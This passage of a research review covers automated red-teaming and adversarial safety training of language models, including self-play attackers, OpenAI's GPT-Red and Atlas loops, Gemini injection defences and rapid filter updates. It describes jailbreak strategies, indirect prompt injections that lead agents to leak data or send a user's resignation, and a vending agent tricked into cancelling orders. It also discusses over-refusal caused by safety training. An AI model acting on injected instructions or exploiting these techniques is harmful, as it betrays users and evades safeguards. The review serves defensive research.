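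Yun and colleagues train the final defender separately from this chain of updates. They pool the successful prompts from all five phases, train an attacker to imitate them, and collect 1,024 prompts from that attacker. They then train the victim on refusals of those prompts. The loop therefore serves to collect better training data, and the defender a developer would deploy needs only one round of safety training.

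This gives the study an unusually good control, in which a GFlowNet attacks a victim that stays fixed during the attack, using the same number of classifier queries. That victim also trains on 1,024 prompts. The loop adds only the updates along the way, which lengthened a run of 22 hours 34 minutes by 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.8%. The design comes close to the equal-budget comparison proposed earlier.

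The attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The four victim models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and came from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) per prompt, averaged over three runs on each of the four models.

| Source of the test attacks | No safety training added | One batch (GFlowNet) | Loop (Active Attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
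| REINFORCE, which only maximises the score | 92.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 81.5% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| GFlowNet | 96.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Active Attacks | 88.8% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

Yun and colleagues' overall averages also include two weaker attackers, which succeeded less than 2% of the time on average even against the original victim models. With them, the average attack success rate is 9.0% after one batch and 0.3% after the loop.

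Each of the last two rows tests one arm against the kind of attack it trained on. The paper's best-known claim, a more than 400-fold improvement, comes from these pairings on the smallest victim model. The loop's attacks beat the one-batch defence 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet's attacks beat the loop's defence 0.07% of the time. Because 0.07% is so close to zero, the ratio between the two rates is very large but isn't much use for estimating how much safer the loop made the model.

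The first two rows are a fairer comparison because neither defence was trained on those attackers. The loop still did better, but most of its advantage comes from a few bad runs of the one-batch defence. Against the PPO attacker on Google's Gemma, that defence blocked 66.67% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 47.14 percentage points over three runs. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce these figures. The other large gaps in these two rows follow much the same pattern.

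One large batch usually worked about as well as the loop against these attackers, but occasionally it left a weakness that an attacker could exploit almost every time. Avoiding such failures would be a good reason to use a loop, but three runs per victim are too few to tell how common these failures are.

The test attackers also resemble one another. They all wrote prompts of at most 20 tokens, mostly blunt questions, and the ones trained by reinforcement learning learned from the same classifier. None used role-play or multi-turn conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks by a patient person who tries different ways of disguising a request.

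Over-refusal is a more serious worry. The published examples of successful attacks include "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?", which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. If such prompts enter the training set, the model learns to refuse reasonable medical questions. Yun and colleagues tested the smallest victim model on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and its scores changed little (from 43.2% to 43.6% on MMLU, for example), but none of these benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmless questions. One defended model blocked every test attack in every run, but a model that refused nearly everything would get the same score.

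The variety of the attacks increased with each phase and levelled off after the fifth. This suggests that a few updates are enough for the search, although it doesn't show how much each phase lowered the final defender's ASR.

Developers may be able to spread the cost of one search over several models. Prompts that the loop collected on the 1.5-billion-parameter victim also worked as training data for nine larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Against the same narrow set of attackers, ASR on those models was between 0.7% and 2.5%, compared with 0.3% to 43.9% when they were trained on the one-batch prompts.

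### Training attacker and defender at the same time

Self-play eliminates separate rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles throughout training. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request to get past the defender, and it then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it can reason privately before it writes.

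Half of the starting requests are harmful and half are harmless. The open classifier WildGuard judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains reward for a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for helping with a harmless one, and loses reward for the opposite. The attacker receives the defender's score with the sign reversed, so it can also win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. This gives the defender a reason not to refuse everything. The attacker also gains reward for rewriting requests without changing whether they are harmful.

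Liu and colleagues support the design by using game theory to show that the defender gives no unsafe answers at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and every other safe answer scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

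The argument is valid but limited. Liu and colleagues say that it describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. "Unsafe" also means whatever the judge marks as unsafe. The proof relies on a defender that can refuse everything, while the game used in training penalises refusals of harmless requests. An appendix treats such penalties as limits on which strategies are allowed, but this rules out the strategy the proof relies on. The proof would then need another safe option, such as a defender that can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is much harder to build than one that refuses everything.

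### Self-play compared with static training data

The experiments covered five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, including a version of Llama with its safety training removed. In the static arm, the defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests. In both arms, the models also trained on their own answers to ordinary requests, to preserve their conversational ability.

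Each cell below lists results for the original model, static training and self-play, in that order. The first three columns show the attack success rate (ASR) per prompt, and the last shows how often the model helped with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks (%) | HarmBench attacks (%) | "Do Anything Now" prompts (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
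| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 | 99.2 / 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 98.4 / 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1 / 43.2 / 24.0 | 65.4 / 26.0 / 22.1 | 93.7 / 45.2 / 39.6 | 99.2 / 89.4 / 80.6 |

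Self-play clearly improved on the original models, but its advantage over static training depends on the test. On WildJailbreak, self-play did better for all five models. On HarmBench, it did better for three and slightly worse for two. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules, static training was slightly better for four of the five. Self-play's advantage was clearest on the test closest to the training data, since the starting requests for training came from a different part of WildJailbreak.

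Self-play also made every model refuse more harmless requests than static training did. The difference was at most two percentage points for four of the models, but almost nine points for the Llama model without safety training. Some of that model's large gain in safety may come from refusing more requests overall.

The two arms differed in their training data as well as in whether the attacker evolved. According to the paper, the static arm trained on plain, undisguised requests, while the self-play defender also saw rewritten ones. Self-play also had 50% more training samples. Its advantage might therefore come from seeing disguised attacks at all, or from having more data. A better control would let the attacker rewrite the requests once, against the original model, and train the static defender on the result.

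Computing time was closer to equal. When training included practice on ordinary requests, self-play and static training each took about three and a half hours on Llama. On the 7B Qwen model, self-play took 2 hours 59 minutes and static training took 2 hours 35 minutes. Without that practice, self-play took about 45% longer than static training. Each run used four H200 graphics processors.

### Adaptive attacks and ordinary ability

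The HarmBench attacks in the table were written in advance, many of them against other models. For a harder test, Liu and colleagues ran three attack methods directly against the Qwen models, none of which were used in training. On the 14B model, self-play lowered the ASR of PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8% and that of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation and selection, from 17.0% to 10.5%. The judges in these tests were different from WildGuard, the judge used in training, so overfitting to WildGuard can't explain the gains.

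X-Teaming was much harder to stop. It breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions over several turns, and it had ten plans for each of 50 requests. Its ASR per goal fell from 76% to 66% on the 14B model (only five fewer requests) and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model (only four fewer). The 3B model improved more, from 88% to 62%. The published results for these three attacks don't include the static arm, so they show that self-play helped, but not whether it helped more than static training.

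Effects on ordinary ability were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, the three Qwen models kept or slightly improved their scores, while Llama's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the 14B model fell from 80.4% to 74.3% and Llama from 77.3% to 69.3%. Scores in the static arm fell about as much, so the evolving attacker probably didn't cause the drop.

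The private reasoning may be part of the cause. A version of self-play without private reasoning or practice on ordinary requests kept the 14B model's IFEval score at 79.9% and had lower ASRs on most of the safety tests. But on Llama, it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A developer couldn't safely choose between the two designs from results on one family of models.

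Simpler defences can also compete with self-play on some tests. In a separate comparison on Llama, CircuitBreaker, an existing method that needs no attacker model, had an attack success rate of 5.0% on "Do Anything Now" prompts, compared with 21.3% for self-play, and was slightly better on HarmBench. It did worse on WildJailbreak and had almost no effect on the 7B Qwen model. Self-play worked on both model families without new settings, which is an advantage for developers with many models to protect.

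It is unclear whether a longer game would help. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps, and their curves show the defender's score against its own attacker rising. But both players change during training, so the rise could reflect a stronger defender, a weaker attacker or both. Testing saved versions of the defender against one fixed set of outside attacks would separate these explanations.

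### Extensions of the loop

Self-play kept the attacker's tactics more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. This is an example of mode collapse, in which an attacker reuses a few successful strategies in new wording. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

The X-Teaming results suggest that more varied single-message attacks don't prepare a defender for long conversations. *MTSA* (2025) applies repeated rounds of attack and retraining to multi-turn conversations and uses MART as a baseline. Its 2,073 attack targets include 397 from HarmBench, so a held-out test of a model trained on them would need different requests.

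Liu and colleagues also point to two concurrent projects, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, train several models together for safety.

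## Continuous red-teaming of production models at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google run red-teaming loops on the models they sell, with far more computation than most academic researchers have. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal-only attacker model that it used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Most of the published results concern prompt injection. OpenAI reports less about jailbreaks, and the model itself seems to have improved little against them.

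### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and learned through self-play against varied defender models. In a typical exercise on indirect injection, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files or fixing a program. Wallace and colleagues interrupt the defender just before it reads something from outside, such as an email or a web page, and let GPT-Red alter that one item. GPT-Red's goal might be to make the defender send a password to an outside address. The defender then reads the altered item and continues its task.

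GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the defender, within a limited number of queries, and revise them based on the responses. Only the final attack counts toward the reward. GPT-Red sometimes has access to every step the defender took, and often to the probability the defender assigned to each word fragment of its answer. Few outsiders get this much information about a commercial model.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack reaches its goal without breaking the rules of the exercise. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by stopping whenever a text looks suspicious.

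In exercises on direct injection, GPT-Red writes a message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. Code can check whether the PIN appears in the answer, which avoids some of the errors a model makes as a judge. But code can also misjudge an answer. In one example, the instructions banned symbols and pictograms, an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code would have counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, so some recorded successes don't reveal a real weakness.

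An attacker that learns from rewards will break the rules if that increases its reward. For example, it might rewrite the output of the defender's search tool, although a real attacker would control at most a page that the tool finds. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, and invalid attacks get no reward. The jailbreak exercises add two checks. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for, say, a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information. The other rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Wallace and colleagues inspected the enforcement of their rules and found it highly effective, but they don't give an error rate.

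The group of defenders is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which the attacker settles on a narrow class of attacks. This often happened in early experiments with a single defender. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, GPT-Red has to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tried this with nine fixed defenders, and attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight. They also trained an attacker against a defender that never learned. The attacker did well against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones, and it was more prone to mode collapse, much as Liu and colleagues found with far smaller models.

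OpenAI used about as much computation for training GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It calls this the largest documented safety training run but doesn't give the amount of computation in GPU hours or dollars.

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company finished training the attacker before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's opponents during this training. The loop therefore runs mainly from one release to the next. Weaker precursors of GPT-Red helped to train earlier GPT models, which later served as opponents for GPT-Red. On its own, GPT-5.6's training looks more like a one-off effort with an exceptionally strong attacker than like continuous red-teaming.

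### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public competition from late 2025, in which people tried to plant indirect prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%.

Query access explains part of this difference. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

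A separate experiment on direct injection measured how much feedback helps an attacker given the same number of queries. The same untrained attacker either sent independent attempts or used each response to improve the next attempt. It achieved more of its goals with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red's training also helped in tests that counted the attacker's tokens. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. Each attacker ran three times.

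OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Attackers that learn and attackers that don't

Self-play costs more than using a ready-made attacker, so it matters whether it produces a better defender. Wallace and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment on direct injection. They trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker:

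- a frozen model, which follows a prompt and never learns;
- a frozen model that can also query the defender and refine its attacks;
- a self-play attacker, which learns along with the defender.

The defender in the self-play arm improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests held out from its training.

The frozen attacker without query access is a rough stand-in for a one-off batch of attacks. It doesn't learn or receive the defender's responses, so it makes little difference whether it generates its attacks before or during the defender's training. Self-play outperformed this arm, which is evidence for a loop. But a competent one-off effort would let the attacker test its drafts on the original model, and the experiment has no such arm. The frozen attacker with query access is a stronger baseline, but it can respond to changes in the defender, so it is also part of a loop.

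The experiment also doesn't show which approach is best at fixed cost. The results follow the defenders during training, and Wallace and colleagues don't report giving the three arms equal computation. Equal numbers of training steps would not use equal computation, because an attacker with query access spends extra computation on rehearsals, and a self-play attacker also has to be trained. A developer could have used the computation saved on the attacker to train longer against one of the frozen models, which might have closed some of the gap.

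The study resolves a doubt about earlier self-play results, in which a defender's score could have risen because the attacker got weaker. Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and defender during training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender. The defenders also improved on the held-out tests, so both sides were getting stronger.

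### What the figures for GPT-5.6 count

OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 range from almost perfect resistance to failure on nearly half of the attacks. All the results in this table concern prompt injection.

| Test | Type of injection | Attacks counted | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red in held-out environments | Direct | Every attempt, against Sol | 0.05% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Direct | Saved attacks from a specialised attacker | 4.1% |
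| GPT-Red in the copy of the 2025 competition | Indirect | Every attempt, with query access | Below 4% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | Indirect | Saved attacks, replayed | 0% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domains | Indirect | Saved attacks and new kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row converts the published defender success rates, which ranged from just over 50% to 89%. This test is the most demanding, partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. For one part of it, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Even a robust model would score low on attacks selected this way. The 0.05% figure, by contrast, is an average over all attempts, including many weak ones.

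The hard tests also differed more from GPT-5.6's training data. OpenAI held out one whole dataset from each area, such as web search, and included no injections against coding agents in the training. The direct injections in the first row also took place in held-out environments, but they came from the attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on.

The type of attack probably matters as well. A direct injection often tries to break a simple rule, while an agent may have to handle an indirect injection in the middle of a long task. Some of the recorded failures may also be labelling errors or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%.

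The perfect result on human attacks comes from replaying attacks that people wrote during the competition and that nobody revised in response to GPT-5.6. The automatic grader recorded one success, but on inspection it was a grading mistake.

The 84% for GPT-5.1 and the figure of below 4% for GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable. The first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, and the second is the average share of attempts that succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt did fall with every release from GPT-5.3 onward, although some earlier models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

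None of these tests used an attacker that had trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, but it was no longer being trained. In the smaller experiment, more training made attackers better against almost every defender, so a successor to GPT-Red would probably succeed against GPT-5.6 more often.

OpenAI added figures for each model to its documentation in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt for indirect injection as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that an attacker will break into a real product. The small differences between the models probably shouldn't guide anyone's choice, because Luna did best here but worst of the three on another OpenAI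 test of indirect injection.

### From one attempt to a thousand

An ASR of 0.05% per attempt means that one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If every attempt had this chance and no attempt affected another, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. For indirect injections against Sol, at 3.77% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 44% in 15 tries.

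These numbers show how quickly small rates add up, but they don't predict how often attackers will succeed. Suppose Sol is vulnerable in only 1% of environments, where GPT-Red succeeds on 5% of attempts, and completely resistant in the rest. The average success rate would still be 0.05% per attempt, but 1,000 attempts in each environment would succeed only in the vulnerable 1%.

Attackers could also succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from failures or by moving to the environments where the model is weakest. GPT-Red may test several drafts on the defender before it submits one, so 1,000 attempts could take many thousands of queries. An attacker who can't test drafts this way might succeed less often per attempt, and one who sends thousands of suspicious messages may lose their account. To replace the illustration with a measurement, OpenAI would need to publish the share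 of goals that GPT-Red reached within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

### How much of the gain came from red-teaming

Successive releases differ in training data and abilities as well as red-teaming, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of their safety training. The company says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. It hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from training on those attacks.

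OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the release, reports scores for several generations of models on known indirect injections, with 1.000 being a perfect score. Connectors link a model to services such as email and calendars. The second test uses stronger versions of the attacks.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
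| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On the connector test, nearly all of the gain came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-Red differ on whether its precursors contributed. Wallace and colleagues say in the paper that attacks from precursors entered the training with GPT-5.2, but OpenAI says in the announcement that this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, the largest improvement on this test came before the loop had affected any released model.

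The second test is more favourable to red-teaming. The score rose from 0.568 for GPT-5.2 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a period when, by both accounts, GPT-Red or its precursors were in use. Robustness on the held-out tests also rose during GPT-5.6's training. Differences between releases can't explain that increase, but other parts of the training might, because it mixed GPT-Red's attacks with many other capability and safety tasks.

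The technique that imitates a model's own reasoning offers more specific evidence. An early version of GPT-Red discovered it, and it worked in 94.8% of cases against GPT-5.1 but 4.1% against GPT-5.6. A general improvement in ability would not obviously cause such a large drop on one technique. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks of this type. If so, the loop can find a serious weakness and largely repair it, which is useful even if the repair doesn't help against other techniques.

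In its documentation, OpenAI describes its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Here too, it is hard to tell how much of the reported improvement came from continuous red-teaming.

### Usefulness after hardening

The injection results would mean little if GPT-5.6 had become robust by losing general abilities or refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI says in the announcement that it tested for both and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it doesn't publish the scores. Wallace and colleagues tested robustness at roughly the same high reasoning level for every model, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the gains, although models can use different amounts of computation at the same setting.

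The system card gives figures for one kind of over-refusal. The score for not refusing harmless requests about advanced biology rose from 0.917 for GPT-5.5 to 0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had added training data specifically on the boundary between harmless and harmful requests in this area, so GPT-Red may not have contributed to the improvement.

Training a model to resist injections could also make it less useful in a way that refusal tests would miss. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the formatting instructions in a shared document. An agent that has learned to ignore all instructions in files would do the work badly without refusing. Tests of whether injection training harms performance on benign tasks should include tasks where the user tells the agent to follow instructions someone else wrote.

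### Little change against jailbreaks

GPT-Red was also trained on jailbreaks, in conversations of one or more turns meant to get the defender to give forbidden help. A scoring guide measured how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and attacks that use images. They don't report how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's jailbreaks.

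OpenAI's own jailbreak test uses conversations in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates. It tests the model without the filters used in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive, because it is still revising the test and because the grader must also withstand the attacks. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for that month's releases, again describes the jailbreak results as comparable to those of recent models.

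The large gains against prompt injection did not come with a visible gain against jailbreaks. This isn't surprising, because multi-turn jailbreaks combine two of the areas in which GPT-Red had less practice. The result also doesn't show that self-play fails against jailbreaks, since OpenAI hasn't yet applied it to them on the same scale.

The results also vary by subject. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety score fell slightly on severe biological requests, from 0.958 to 0.943, but rose on cybersecurity requests drawn from real use, from 0.928 to 0.981.

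### Searching for universal jailbreaks

For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI relies on filters as well as the model's training. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks that would get past both.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%. After OpenAI added further protections, the attacker completed none with the same jailbreak.

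This is one full cycle of a red-teaming loop for jailbreaks, with a measurement before and after the repair. But the 0% applies only to the jailbreak that OpenAI found and fixed. OpenAI would have had to repeat the search at the same cost against the updated system to learn whether the repair made new jailbreaks more expensive to find.

The UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI repaired the jailbreaks it reported, but the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find more like them. It had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the monitoring model and immediate feedback on whether a filter had flagged a message. The hours it needed are therefore not an estimate of how long a criminal would take.

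This is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, while the institute could see why an attack had failed and change it. OpenAI's safeguards seem to work well against known methods but much less well against a well-informed, persistent attacker.

OpenAI says the stronger filters block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, but can also interfere with legitimate work. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

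### The ChatGPT Atlas loop

In December 2025, OpenAI had described a faster loop that deals with indirect prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser. As in the later GPT-Red project, OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it test draft attacks in a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, and OpenAI hopes that access to it will let the company find weaknesses before they do.

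In one of the attacks it found, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while going through the inbox, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. After one such discovery, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards. The company also adds techniques it observes in real attacks to this process, so it doesn't rely entirely on what its own attacker finds.

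The Atlas post shows that a company can run the whole loop on a live product, from discovery to release. OpenAI says that the loop shows "early promise", but it gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much harder the product became to attack. It also doesn't report how long the repair took, what it cost or whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks. Because OpenAI released the retrained model and the new safeguards together, even a large drop in attack success would not have shown which of them was responsible.

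### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind studied its own red-teaming in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025), which covers Gemini models that use tools on a user's behalf. Some of these tools fetch text from untrusted sources, where an attacker can plant instructions that lead the model to mishandle the user's data or permissions. Google DeepMind continuously runs a suite of automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini.

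The attacks also provide training data. According to SecurityBrief, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on examples of indirect injection generated by its automated red-teaming, which taught the model to ignore the planted instructions. SecurityWeek reports that this made Gemini 2.5 more resilient.

Google DeepMind also tested defences that don't require retraining the model. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from real instructions. In self-reflection, the model is prompted to check its own behaviour. Both worked against static attacks, which are written in advance and don't change, but became much less effective when the attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind concluded that "relying on defences tested only against static attacks offers a false sense of security".

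To find out whether fine-tuning has helped, a developer should also let the attackers start again against the new model, with the same budget they had against the old one. The model's training examples come from particular attacks, and it may learn to recognise those attacks without learning to ignore planted instructions in general. SecurityWeek calls defences inside the model "only a partial and probably transitory answer" because advanced attackers adapt.

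By this standard, some of OpenAI's results are stronger evidence than others. The perfect scores on human attacks and on connectors come from known attacks, which GPT-5.6 might resist even if slightly changed versions would succeed. The rate of just under 4% on the copy of the competition is worse but more informative, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. A stricter test would also let GPT-Red train against GPT-5.6 before attacking it.

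Google has continued to repeat the cycle. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that developers cannot solve indirect injection once and move on. Google DeepMind (2025) also combines continuous, adaptive testing with several layers of defence, so another layer may still stop an injection that gets past the model.

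## Updating safety filters after new jailbreaks are found

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can update a safety filter instead of retraining the main model. The filter checks what users send, what the model answers, or both. It is usually a classifier, often a small language model trained for this one task. It can also be a probe, a much smaller program that takes the main model's internal calculations as its input. Retraining either one takes less computation than retraining the main model and can't damage the main model's other abilities. But a filter can block harmless requests, and it adds some computation to every conversation.

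*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer filters. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the benefits of training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Like the other main studies of this approach, the paper covers jailbreaks and plain requests for harmful help, not prompt injection.

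### From one attack to a new filter

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, perhaps by human review, even if such checks are too slow to run while the model is answering.
2. A language model writes variants. It summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then applies that strategy to a different harmful request.
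3. The developer retrains the filter on the jailbreak, its variants and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. The developer checks harmless traffic. The filter gives each input a score and blocks those above a threshold, so the developer can set the threshold to keep refusals where they were before the update.

The second step resembles automated red-teaming, but it searches for more attacks of a known kind rather than new kinds. The developer relies on outsiders to discover new methods, so the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues accept this where each failure does little harm, for example because a criminal would need a long series of answers. If a single answer could cause a disaster, an update would come too late.

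### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* appears to be the first direct test of this procedure. Peng and colleagues put the same filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of three models (GPT-4o, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral) and attacked them with six strategies:

- PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request;
- ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task, such as completing a program;
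- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing;
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance;
- Crescendo, which approaches the forbidden topic over several turns;
- Cipher, which encodes the request.

Many-shot jailbreaking failed completely against the filter until Peng and colleagues added text aimed at the filter itself. A filter made from a language model can be manipulated like any other language model, so it also needs red-teaming.

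The study compared five ways to respond to new jailbreaks. The first fine-tuned the filter. The second had a language model write regular expressions, patterns that match particular strings of text. The third trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth showed the filter the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt. The fifth added a protective reminder to the user's message. Each method received between one and 25 successful examples of every jailbreak strategy, along with variants from 1,000 attempts per strategy.

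Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test attacks that drew a harmful answer. After one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning and regular expressions both cut ASR more than 15-fold on new attacks of the same kind. Fine-tuning did best, cutting it by an average of 99.6%, or more than 240-fold.

Peng and colleagues then altered the attacks as a real attacker might after being blocked, for example by switching to a different code or hiding the request in a different task. Fine-tuning still cut ASR by 93.6%, again more than 15-fold. Regular expressions lost much more of their effectiveness, probably because a pattern that matches one wording easily misses another.

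ASR across the original and altered attacks was 12% when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the single example, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently. The variants didn't all have to be good. Some of those that Peng and colleagues published no longer contained the harmful request, including one asking how to build a device to warn a community of an emergency.

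Refusals of ordinary queries rose under all five methods, and least under fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues call the increases acceptable, but their test is mild. The ordinary queries and the harmless training examples both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that its creators had filtered for inappropriate content. A filter could do well on this test and still block a nurse who asks about overdoses.

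The altered attacks were also variations on strategies the filter had already been trained on. Peng and colleagues didn't train on five strategies and test on the sixth, and they report no test in which an attacker refined its attempts against the updated filter. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that one example can be enough to block most attacks that closely resemble it. This is useful when thousands of people copy a jailbreak from a forum, but less useful against the person who invented it.

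### When successful attacks make bad training data

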